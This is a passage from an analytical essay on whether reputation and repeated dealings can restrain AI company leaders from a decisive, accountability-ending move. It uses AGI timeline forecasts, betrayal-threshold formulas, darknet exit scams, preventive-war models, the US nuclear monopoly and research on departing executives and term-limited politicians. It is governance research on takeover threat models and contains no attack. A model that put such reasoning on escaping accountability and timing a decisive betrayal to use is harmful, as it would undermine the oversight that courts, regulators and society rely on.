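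Bigoni and colleagues added random endings to fast games, in which 240 volunteers in Bologna could switch moves six or seven times a second. In games of about 60 seconds, cooperation was 66% with fixed endings and 67% with random ones. In games of about 20 seconds, cooperation was 63% with fixed endings and 52% with random ones, the reverse of what Dal Bó had found. With experience, players also delayed their final defections, whereas players in slower games learn to defect earlier.

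Bigoni and colleagues attribute the lower figure for short random games to learning. When lengths vary unpredictably, players have trouble telling whether a game went badly because of their strategy or because it stopped early, so they take longer to stop defecting. This explanation has little bearing on an event that happens once. The more useful finding is that a known end harmed cooperation very little when partners could answer a betrayal almost immediately.

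In both experiments, the two sides moved at the same speed, but AI companies may speed up while regulators, courts and legislatures don't. If Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, they improved as much during METR's 11-week review as they previously would have in about 21 weeks.

Suppose a betrayal would gain a company as much as two years of good standing, because its partners would need a year to respond. If the relationship has a 10% chance of ending each year, keeping that standing outweighs any betrayal worth up to 5.9 years of it, so restraint is secure. If the company learns to do three times as much before its partners can respond, the betrayal is worth six years and restraint fails, even though nobody's view of the future has changed. If the partners then cut their response time to four months, the betrayal would again be worth two years.

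A faster company may also gain more from each year of being trusted. If that gain tripled as well, the betrayal would again be worth only two years of being trusted, and the incentive to betray would be unchanged. But there is no particular reason for the two gains to rise together. The gain from betrayal would rise more if the extra speed let the company finish something that its partners would otherwise have stopped halfway.

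### Putting forecasts through the formula

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without, even if they were the best in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is equivalent to a yearly chance of about 31% to 60%, counting from their announcement in November 2026.

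Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its milestone is commercially available AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, or 1.6% a year. The remaining 20% chance of no such AI this century also leaves no agreed latest date from which cooperation could unravel.

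The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's findings. Even then, its forecasts seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert expected the best model at the end of the year to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

These are forecasts of a technology, and its arrival is a different event from the end of the relationship. Courts, rivals and voters might still be able to punish a company afterwards. So let a be the yearly chance that the technology arrives, and k the chance that its arrival puts the leader beyond later reward and punishment. If it doesn't, assume that dealings continue safely and that standing is worth as much as before. The largest temptation that standing outweighs, N years' worth, then satisfies

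N = 0.95[(1 − a)(1 + N) + 20a(1 − k)].

The first term covers a year in which the technology does not arrive, and the second covers a year in which it arrives and the relationship survives. In the second case, the leader has that year's standing and a future worth another 19.

| Forecast | k = 100% | k = 90% | k = 50% | k = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 1.6% a year | 14.3 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 18.5 |
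| AI Futures Project, lower figure, 31% a year | 1.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 17.3 |
| AI Futures Project, higher figure, 60% a year | 0.6 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 17.2 |

The choice of forecast changes the answer more than twentyfold for a leader who is certain that transformative AI ends all accountability, but by less than a factor of two for one who thinks the odds are even. Short timelines therefore do fairly little to weaken restraint unless a leader also feels sure about what comes afterwards, which is much harder to forecast than model performance.

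The values in the table also have an upper limit. A leader who discounts the future by 5% a year will never give up a gain worth more than 19 years of standing to protect their reputation, even in a relationship that lasts forever. If a decisive move were worth a century of standing to such a leader, reputation could not restrain them under any forecast.

The relevant forecast is the leader's own, and leaders have been predicting short timelines for some time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. A leader who was 90% sure of that would have put the yearly chance of its arrival at about 37%, already above the AI Futures Project's lower figure.

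Forecasts also move in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that several of the AI Futures Project's forecasters pushed their dates back during 2025. Two of them brought theirs forward again in 2026. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. At that time, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the pace of progress that they inferred from METR's report three months later. A leader who betrayed people because one revision brought the date forward could face years of dealing with them if the next revision pushed it back.

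## Whether one decisive move counts as a last round

A leader who makes a decisive move chooses when the relationship ends, whereas so far outside events have set the end and leaders could only guess at its date. But the move might fail, and then later rounds would follow and go very badly for whoever tried it.

Let p be the chance of success, W the prize, L the punishment after failure and V the value of staying in good standing. A leader who cares only about personal payoff attempts the move if

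pW − (1 − p)L > V,

which is the same as p > (V + L)/(W + L).

An endless relationship is worth 19 years of standing to a leader who discounts the future by 5% a year, and the table starts from that value. V, L and W are all measured in years of standing.

| Situation | V | L | W | Lowest p that justifies an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end in sight | 19 | 19 | 100 | 32% |
| End near | 1.9 | 1.9 | 100 | 4% |
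| No end in sight, prize ten times larger | 19 | 19 | 1,000 | 4% |
| End near, but courts can still punish failure | 1.9 | 19 | 100 | 18% |
| No end in sight, very harsh punishment | 19 | 100 | 100 | 60% |

An approaching end makes a leader reckless by shrinking V and L, while a great prize does so by raising W. Someone who watched a leader gamble on a 10% chance could not tell which had happened. Only the shrinking of V and L is a final-period effect, because a leader drawn by the prize would make the same move in the middle of a long relationship.

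The two causes also need different remedies. If a leader thinks the end is near, good evidence that partners and courts will outlast transformative AI restores V and L, and the threshold returns to 32%. The same evidence does nothing for a leader who already expected a long future and wants a prize of 1,000. Standing would have to become 16 times more valuable to bring that leader's threshold back to 32%, so it would probably be easier to shrink the prize or make success less likely. (V can also be low because a leader is already losing everything, which is a separate problem.)

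In a true last round V and L are both zero, so any chance of success is enough. A leader who is nearly certain that a decisive move will work gives L little weight, so overconfidence can have much the same effect as a last round. If the true chance is 20% and the other numbers are those in the top row, the attempt is worth about 5 years of standing on average, against 19 for doing nothing, but a leader who believes the chance is 90% will still make it.

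### Odds that nobody can test

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers whether advanced AI could let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse such a strike. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

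If a plan has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9% of the time, the whole plan works 37% of the time. If each step works only 99.8% of the time, that falls to 14%. Misjudging each step's reliability by a tenth of a percentage point is therefore enough to change whether the plan clears the 32% threshold. Seizing power within a country might take fewer steps, but more of them would depend on the behavior of surprised and frightened people.

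Secrecy improves a leader's real odds of success but makes them harder to judge. A leader planning a betrayal can't ask officials or employees whether they would resist, and the few confidants who know the plan are likely to favour it. Those who might resist have secrets too. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes how Russian leaders, almost certain they would win, refused to compromise with Japan before their war of 1904. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates added up to far more than 100%. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than Russia realised, but could not prove this without giving away its plans.

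Optimists are also the people most likely to act. Suppose ten leaders could each attempt a decisive move with a true 20% chance of success, and each has a 10% chance of overestimating the odds enough to put them above the threshold for acting. If their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them makes the attempt.

There is a little evidence that beliefs about the prize affect how people handle the rules. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government in a scenario where artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. But they were choosing policy in an exercise and risked nothing themselves.

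### Operators who choose their own last day

Darknet markets are hidden websites where people trade drugs, stolen data and other illegal goods. Many hold the buyer's money in escrow until the goods arrive. In an exit scam, the operators shut the site without warning and keep the money in escrow. An exit scam is probably the closest commercial parallel to a decisive move, because the operators spend months or years earning trust and then choose which round is the last.

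ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, followed 31 markets from 2011 to 2019. Twelve ended in exit scams, police raided nine, operators closed three voluntarily and seven were still running. Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro, in *Dark Ending*, counted ten exit scams, six voluntary closures and five police takedowns among 21 major markets, nearly all of which closed between late 2019 and mid-2022.

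Operators who chose their last day, rather than being shut down by police, stole from their users in 12 of 15 cases in the earlier data and 10 of 16 in the later data. Researchers had to infer some of these endings from public information, and a quiet arrest can look like a scam. Even so, a good record offered users little protection. Empire Market was the largest darknet market when its operators left with about $30 million in 2020. Aurora Market's administrators told an interviewer that greedy operators would run off with three to five million after about five months. About three months after the interview, they carried out an exit scam themselves.

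Some markets close honestly. In 2021, White House Market announced that it had met its goals and was retiring. It stopped accepting new users and orders, and closed once sellers had filled the open orders. Its operators were anonymous and no court would have enforced their promises, so this looks like a committed type keeping its promises in the last round. But Wang and colleagues point out that operators who close gracefully might carry their reputation to a new market, in which case it wasn't quite the last round.

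The timing of closures fits the attempt condition but does not show whether V or W matters more. Wang and colleagues tracked six markets and concluded that a market is most likely to close when it is growing fast towards its peak or when it is under attack. Fast growth raises W by filling the escrow account, while attacks lower V by making the market's future less valuable. Six markets is a small sample, and two of them probably closed because of the police, who also notice growing markets.

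*Dealing with Uncertainty* estimates that being a reliable seller on a darknet market brought in about $1,650 of extra revenue a week, and finds that sellers could carry only part of their reputation from one platform to another. The revenue estimate doesn't cover market operators. Their reputations were presumably worth much more, yet many operators still gave them up.

Darknet exit scams differ from a decisive move by an AI company in several ways. An exit scam almost always works, because the operators already hold the money and only have to disappear. They act under false names, so L is small. An AI company's leader would act under a real name, against opponents who could fight back. Darknet operators are also criminals by occupation, so opportunists are probably more common among them than among executives.

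The victims' situations also differ, because users of a closed market can move to another, while society would have nowhere else to go after a successful decisive move. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that total trade recovered within nine days of a closure on average, and that after five days about 85% of the expected returning users were trading on another market.

This resilience may explain why trust did not unravel. Darknet users knew that operators often ran off with the money, yet trade grew from 2014 until late 2018. Each user risked only what was in escrow at the time and could accept a substantial chance of losing it. People who expect to lose everything in a betrayal have much more reason to act before it happens.

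### Acting before the betrayal

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. A longer relationship doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

A single decisive move is a harder problem than future rounds mattering less to a leader. In the trust game, society survives each betrayal and can respond to it. But if one betrayal removes society's ability to respond, even a perfectly patient leader has no reason to fear punishment.

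Whether the gunslingers' problem leads to war depends on how much striking first helps. Suppose the side that strikes first wins 70% of the time, and each side's losses from fighting equal 15% of what is at stake. Striking first is then worth 55% of the stakes to either side, so each would need at least that much to accept peace, and no division can give both sides 55%. If the losses are 25%, each side needs only 45% and peace is possible. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages rarely cause wars by themselves, and more often leave less room for a deal. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, they did not reason that war was inevitable no matter what they agreed to.

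Gradual changes in power can have the same effect. Suppose a state is strong today but expects its rival to overtake it. The rival could promise to be generous later, and both would prefer a kept promise to war. But once the rival is stronger, nothing will hold it to its word. Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders ran serious risks in 1914 partly because Russia's army was growing, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger.

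Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for this. Let s be the increase in the rising side's chance of winning, and c the share of the stakes that fighting destroys. If both sides are very patient, the declining side prefers to fight now when

s(1 − c) > c.

The declining side will fight if it would lose more by waiting than both sides would save by not fighting. If fighting destroys 20% of the stakes, a shift in power of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 10%, the threshold is about 11 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough. Powell shows that the same logic covers preventive wars, first strikes, disputes over strategic territory and some models of coups. Deciding not to strike first shifts power because it gives the other side the chance to do so.

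This is how unraveling could reach the present. A government that expects an AI company to outgrow it has a reason to act before the last round if it believes the company will later be able to break its promises, even if it doesn't think badly of the company's leader. Since a government usually loses much less by halting a company than by fighting a war, c is small, and a modest expected shift could justify early action. However, these models assume that nobody can enforce agreements. Companies are subject to laws, so a government can rely on a company's promises for as long as it expects its courts to be able to enforce them.

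States have no such courts above them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Its author thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain an advantage nobody could resist. It could then break treaties without being punished, so rivals might attack before it succeeded, even though they would accept a promise to share the benefits if they could rely on it.

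In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to use this fear to create stability. They propose a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that nobody would know when to act, so the two sides would live in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This is a good objection, because a threat to stop the last round works only if people can recognise that round.

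Expecting a rival to win doesn't always lead to an attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. Leaders in Beijing might also doubt that the US government could control what a private lab had built. Mueller argues that beliefs like these matter more for peace than how close AGI really is.

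### Does AI turn repeated dealings into one round?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, argues that one decisive move might count as a last round. Countries that overfish can learn to cooperate because they meet repeatedly, can see the damage, and gain less by cheating as fish run out. In the most pessimistic picture of an AGI race, whoever reaches AGI first locks in the lead. The damage is also hidden until then, and the prize doesn't shrink. The post adds that the prize need not be real, as long as the people deciding whether to race believe in it.

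The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the premise that racing to build AI is the better choice whatever the other side does.

A model from the research organisation RAND shows what the disagreement turns on. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose cautious or accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does if

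(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 6, the left-hand side is 16, so both countries race. If c were above 16, the countries would instead face a coordination problem, in which each would be cautious if it expected the other to be. The two posts therefore differ mainly over how the gain from being first compares with the danger of rushing.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives, which ends the game. Suppose that before then, ordinary AI progress earns each country 3 in a year when both are cautious and 1 in a year when both race, while a country that races alone gets 5. Both promise caution and threaten to race forever if the other cheats. With these payoffs, the promise holds only if the chance of AGI arriving within a year is below about 41%. If the advantage of being first were ten times larger, the limit would be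 about 11%.

So repeated dealings can still restrain countries in a game that one event will end, provided the event is not too close and the prize is not too big. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for AI that surpasses top experts are equivalent to a yearly chance of 31% to 60%, so some are below the 41% limit and others are above it. The model assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, and a rising chance would make cooperation harder.

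*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. In its basic game between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most growth, but each side sabotages the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

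### Clarity near the end

Some people expect the last stage to make cooperation easier. *AI endgame*, a set of forum notes, compares it with the endgame in chess, when few pieces are left and players can calculate instead of relying on rules of thumb. Labs might know by then who is ahead, by how much, and how dangerous the next step is. Once a lab has a powerful model, it could also demonstrate it to rivals and ask them to be more open in return. A reader replied that wars and elections are better comparisons than board games, and that it isn't clear they become easier to understand towards the end.

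In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps makes a related argument about states. She thinks the danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI, when countries misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. Reaching AGI sooner could be safer, in her view, if governments could follow one another's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. But she concedes that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself a danger, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety.

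Better information would help with one of Fearon's two problems, uncertainty about relative strength. If Russia had known how strong Japan was in 1904, it might well have compromised. But the declining state in the preventive-war model already has complete information. Both sides agree about who is stronger now and who will be soon, and they fight because no promise about the future is believable. Better information could make such a war more likely by showing the declining side how little time it has.

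If a lab shows that its lead is small, or that it cannot act without other people's consent, its partners will lower their estimate of p and have less reason to act early. If it shows a model that could win a decisive advantage, it tells them that the last round is close. A lab with good intentions would therefore want to prove that it can't make the decisive move, which a demonstration of raw ability does not do.

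### The American nuclear monopoly

Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. It distrusted the Soviet Union and was sure to lose its advantage, which made this the time to strike according to the preventive-war argument. A few prominent people called for an ultimatum or an attack, but the government did not go to war to keep its monopoly.

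The attempt condition explains much of this without appeal to reputation. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee of American officers led by Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic offensive would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of western Europe. So p was low and L was high, and a war would have destroyed much of what the winner hoped to gain.

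American leaders also misjudged how long they had. In mid-1949, US intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in 1953. Anyone who had planned to strike in the last year of the monopoly would have missed the chance. An actor who can choose when to make a decisive move may still not know when the opportunity will disappear.

The Soviet Union had good reason to expect an American attack, but it did not strike first either. It hurried to build its own bomb, with help from spies. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its weapons once an international authority controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, in part because it would have had to accept inspections while the Americans still had the bomb. This was a mild form of the commitment problem, since distrust prevented an agreement and fed an arms race but did not start a war. The danger continued after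 the American monopoly ended. Sarah Kreps, writing in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, blames deep uncertainty between 1945 and 1962 for repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that AGI lacks what eventually made nuclear weapons manageable, including the ability to retaliate after a first strike and decades to build up diplomacy. The world also lacked those safeguards between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet the Americans did not attempt a decisive move. This is some reassurance that a temporary monopoly need not end in one. But it is a single case, and the Americans had good reason to think such a move was unlikely to succeed, so we can infer little from it about a leader who thinks success is likely.

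## Chief executives and officeholders close to departure

Chief executives retire every week, and many politicians face term limits. A final year in office is a much milder kind of last round than a decisive move, but enough leaders have had one to study the effects statistically.

### The horizon problem

Suppose a project would cost a company $10 million this year and bring in $20 million four years from now. If the company values a dollar received a year later at 95 cents, that return is worth about $16.3 million now, so the project is worth doing. But the chief executive retires in two years and earns a bonus of 1% of each year's profit. Approving the project would reduce the chief executive's bonus by $100,000 this year, and a successor would collect the bonus on the return.

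Leaders who are about to leave tend to neglect results that will arrive after they have gone, which economists call the horizon problem. Owning shares can solve it. If investors understand the project, the company's value rises by $6.3 million as soon as the chief executive approves it. An executive who owns 2% of the company then gains about $126,000, which is more than the lost bonus.

### Why career concerns fade

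A manager who hopes for a better job has a reason to work hard even without a bonus. The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that such career concerns would often be enough to discipline managers, because the labour market pays them according to their records. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) models this idea formally.

In the model, a manager's output each year is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows exactly how talented the manager is. Employers pay what they expect the manager to produce, and revise their estimate of the manager's talent after each year's results. They know that managers work hard to impress them and allow for it, so the effort doesn't raise their estimate. But a manager who worked less than employers expected would look less talented than they were.

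Suppose employers' first guess about a manager carries as much weight as one year of results, and the manager works for ten years. An extra unit of output in the first year raises the manager's total later pay by 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 1.93 units. An extra unit adds 0.65 in the fifth year, 0.1 in the ninth, and nothing in the tenth. The reward shrinks partly because fewer years are left and partly because employers already have a long record to judge by.

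Holmström's model has no final year, but managers' effort still fades, solely because employers finish learning how talented the managers are. If talent keeps changing, employers never finish learning, and effort settles at a steady level. Holmström concluded that Fama was right only under narrow assumptions, including that managers care as much about later pay as about pay today. Heinsalu's (2018) *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* corrected some mathematical errors in the model without qualitatively changing its results.

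If career concerns weaken as chief executives near retirement, companies should tie their pay more closely to performance. *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1991) found support for this in data on chief executives' pay and their companies' share prices. Some boards therefore seem to anticipate the problem and adjust pay to offset it, which makes it harder for researchers to detect.

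### Research budgets and reported profits

The horizon problem should be easy to see in research and development (R&D), which costs money now and pays off late. In the best-known study, published in 1991, Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan found that chief executives spent less on R&D in their final years in office. The effect was weaker among those who owned more of the company's shares, as the example above would suggest.

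Other researchers have struggled to confirm that chief executives cut R&D spending before they leave. Gibbons and Murphy expected such cuts too, but reported in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* (1992) that spending on R&D and advertising tended to be highest in a chief executive's final years. Liu and Liu (2020), in *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee*, list two more studies that found no cuts before retirement, and one that attributed the cuts to poor company performance. A struggling company may cut its research budget and also lose its chief executive.

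Boards may also be preventing the cuts. One study that Liu and Liu review found that as chief executives neared retirement, those who raised R&D spending received more stock options and those who lowered it received fewer. It found no such link when retirement was far off. Liu and Liu examined 13,606 company-years at large and medium-sized US firms from 1998 to 2011. Chief executives close to retirement were more likely to cut R&D if they had more power over the board or if the directors had served for a long time. This suggests that chief executives near retirement are tempted to cut R&D, but that an attentive board can often stop them.

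Fixed-term contracts offer a cleaner test, because both sides know the end date from the start. According to the management magazine strategy+business, one analysis of such contracts found that investment fell by 8% in the second-to-last year and by another 9% in the last. *The CEO Horizon Problem and Managerial Slack in China* (Fang, He and Conyon, 2018) found that listed Chinese companies became more wasteful in a chief executive's last two years.

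Departing executives might also make profits look better than they are. Reported profit depends partly on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and optimistic estimates raise this year's profit at the expense of later years. Liu and Liu report that one researcher found this pattern before retirement among chief executives whose pensions depended on performance. Other researchers found no such pattern, or found that reported profits were unusually cautious before a change of leader. The theoretical paper *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* concludes that managers would manipulate results more in their final years even under the best possible pay contract.

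### When the end comes as a surprise

A leader who suddenly concludes that the future is short is more like a chief executive facing a serious illness or a death in the family than one nearing retirement. In *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019) searched news reports for US chief executives who fell seriously ill, or had a close relative fall seriously ill or die, between 1992 and 2015. They kept 60 cases in which the chief executive stayed in the job for a while afterwards. These executives left sooner than others, and in most cases they knew about the illness or death before investors did. In a later case, Sergio Marchionne, the head of Fiat Chrysler, had cancer treatment without his company's knowledge for more than a year before he died in 2018.

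Compared with similar firms, the 60 companies cut R&D by 0.75% of total assets and capital spending by 1.84%. They raised payouts to shareholders by 2.45% of assets. Their profits and share prices then improved. Aktas and colleagues found no increase in accounting manipulation or the chief executives' pay, and concluded that these leaders were mostly cutting waste. A chief executive who no longer worries about keeping the job may find it easier to cancel a pet project.

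Illness and grief also drain people's energy, which could explain some of the drop in investment. But the results don't fit well with the idea that leaders start looting once their time horizon shortens. R&D cuts before retirement aren't clear evidence of misconduct either, since they might be good for shareholders. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* points out that companies publish their R&D spending, so it is an odd place for an executive to hide misconduct.

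Some leaders become bolder towards the end. In *CEO career horizon and innovation*, Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu (2025) studied the patents of 105 US oil and gas companies from 2003 to 2017. They compared patents in renewable energy, a radical bet for these companies, with patents for reducing pollution from fossil fuels, a safe one. Companies leaned most towards renewables when their chief executive was far from retirement or close to it, and least in between. Joo and colleagues think that executives in mid-career protect their short-term results, while those near the end want to leave a legacy. If this is right, it may help explain why studies that looked for a straight-line effect disagree. However, a patent can take years of work, so some patents from an executive's last years may reflect much earlier decisions.

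### Rewards that arrive after retirement

Retirement doesn't always end a chief executive's career. Brickley, Coles and Linck (1998), in *What Happens to CEOs After They Retire?*, followed 277 people who left the top job at large US companies around 1990. Two years later, half still had a seat on their old company's board. According to the University of Rochester's *Lure of Board Service Can Positively Impact Performance of Soon-to-Retire CEOs* (1997), those who kept their seats had produced 10.7% higher annual stock returns in their final years than those who lost them. Board seats can also pay well. Three years after leaving, a former head of 3M earned an estimated $597,900 in a year from seats on nine large companies' boards.

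Lee (2007), in *What's happened over the past 10 years to the selection of retired CEOs*, repeated the analysis with 250 chief executives who left between 1998 and 2002. Two years after leaving, 94% held at least one board seat, up from 75% in the earlier group. The link between stock returns and staying on their own company's board had become much stronger. But good accounting results no longer helped them win seats at other companies, and good stock returns slightly reduced their chances.

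These seats give an executive something to lose in the final year, like the reward that players held back until the end in the two-round game with the Settle option. But executives get them for good results, and a partner of an AI company would care much more about honesty. None of this research tested whether honest executives get more seats than dishonest ones with the same returns.

### Politicians who cannot run again

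Term limits allow better comparisons than retirement, because the law sets the date regardless of the politician's health, age or performance. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied US governors from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending were higher under governors who could not run again, but only if they were Democrats. When Besley and Case added data up to the mid-1990s, they found that the effect had gradually disappeared.

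*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) explains why. Early in the period, most governors with a term limit could serve only one term. Many states later allowed two, so a governor in a final term had now won re-election once, and voters had already removed many of the weaker ones. Alt and colleagues separated this selection effect from the effect of incentives. Among governors in the same term, those who could run again oversaw faster growth and lower taxes, spending and borrowing costs than those who could not. Among governors who could not run again, those in a second term did better than those in a first. The two effects were about the same size, so choosing better people can roughly make up for the weaker incentives of a last term.

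In the model behind this work, voters select for competence. Competent leaders are good for a state budget, but a competent opportunist who attempted a decisive move would also be more likely to succeed.

The best evidence on dishonesty is from Brazil, where mayors can serve two terms in a row. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and sending in auditors. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the reports from 476 towns to measure the share of federal money lost to rigged contracts, inflated prices and theft. The share was 5.5% under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. After allowing for other differences between the towns, they estimate that mayors who could run again stole 27% less.

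Ferraz and Finan also tested other explanations for the gap. Second-term mayors might have had more practice at stealing, but the gap remained when they were compared with first-term mayors who had equally long political careers. They might have been more skilled politicians, since voters had re-elected them, but the gap also remained in a comparison with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. The towns might have differed too, but the gap also appeared between towns where the incumbent had barely won the previous election and towns where the incumbent had barely lost to a new mayor. Few second-term mayors had much of a political future to protect. Only 12% won the office back in 2008, and 9% ran for higher office.

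The gap between first-term and second-term mayors varied a great deal from town to town. It was small in towns with a local public prosecutor or local media. In towns without local media, the chance of re-election cut corruption by nine percentage points. A plausible reason is that prosecutors and journalists can still hurt a mayor who will never face the voters again. If so, a last term works like the last round of a repeated game only when voters alone can punish the mayor.

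The prospect of re-election made no such difference to violations that voters were unlikely to notice, such as having too few bidders for a road that still got built, as one would expect if mayors were protecting their reputations.

Evidence from other settings is more mixed. Alt and colleagues' review of earlier research on the US Congress reports that members vote less often in their final term, but that studies disagree about whether they vote differently. *Term Limits for Mayors and Fiscal Policy* (Dalle Nogare and Hessami, 2014) found that in 106 Italian cities, spending, including favours for local interests, rose before elections in which the mayor could run again. Mayors who could not run had no reason to buy votes. Leaders who expect future dealings have a reason to please the people who can reward them, even when those people want the wrong things.

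List and Sturm (2006) apply the same logic to issues that most voters care little about, such as environmental policy. A small group of voters may care about nothing else, so a governor who privately disagrees with them has reason to give them what they want until the last term and then stop. AI safety could easily be such an issue. A leader who adopted safety commitments to please a few committed employees and officials would have no reason to keep the commitments once those people's support stopped mattering.

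### Organisations that outlast their leaders

Every member of an organisation eventually leaves, yet many organisations last for generations. Jacques Crémer's *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) explains how they can last if members leave at different times.

In one example, a partnership has three people who each serve three years, with one joining and one leaving every year. A year of work takes effort worth 2 to the partner and produces output worth 3, which all three share equally. Nobody works in their last year, and the others accept this. The two newer partners work if the newer partners in every earlier year did.

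A younger partner's share of the output is 2, which just offsets the effort of working. In the last year, a partner still gets 2 without working. A younger partner who shirked would get 1 that year from the other younger partner's work, then nothing, because the partnership would stop cooperating. Younger partners therefore do better by working until their last year, and cooperation continues indefinitely even though everyone knows when each partner will leave.

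If the partners learn that the whole partnership will close in ten years, nobody will work in the closing year. The partners in the year before then have no free year to look forward to, so they stop working too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the present. Staggered careers can therefore protect an organisation when individual members leave, but not when the organisation itself has a known end date.

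Some evidence from real companies supports this mechanism. Abakah, Ibrahim and Hussainey found in *Subordinate Executives Horizon and Firm Policies* that long-term investment grew faster in companies where the executives below the chief executive had more years left before retirement, even after allowing for the chief executive's own horizon. People who expect to run the company in ten years have a reason to stop the current boss from harming its long-term prospects. But the pattern may also arise because younger executives prefer to join growing companies.

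A company's name can also restrain an owner who is about to leave. Kreps's idea is that a good name outlives the people behind it, so a departing owner can sell it. If an owner could either gain 10 by cheating the last customers or sell an unspoiled name for 30, the owner does better to stay honest until the sale. Steven Tadelis, in *What's in a Name?* (1999), studied markets in which customers don't notice that a business has changed hands. Good names are valuable in these markets, but bad sellers buy some of them to hide behind. The prospect of a sale therefore restrains the old owner but doesn't guarantee that the new one will be a good seller.

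### Founders who expect to stay

Most founders of AI companies are not about to retire, and many own large stakes in their companies, so the ordinary horizon problem should be mild for them. They may also care more about their companies than other chief executives do. Silberzahn and Arregle (2019) studied large US companies and found that the tendency of chief executives to avoid capital investment near retirement depends partly on whether they are lone founders. They connect this result to how closely founders identify with their companies.

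A large stake gives a founder a reason to look after the company, but society also needs the founder to look after other people's interests. Misleading a regulator, for example, may raise the share price. If a founder expected a decisive move to make the company enormously valuable, owning shares would add to the temptation to make it.

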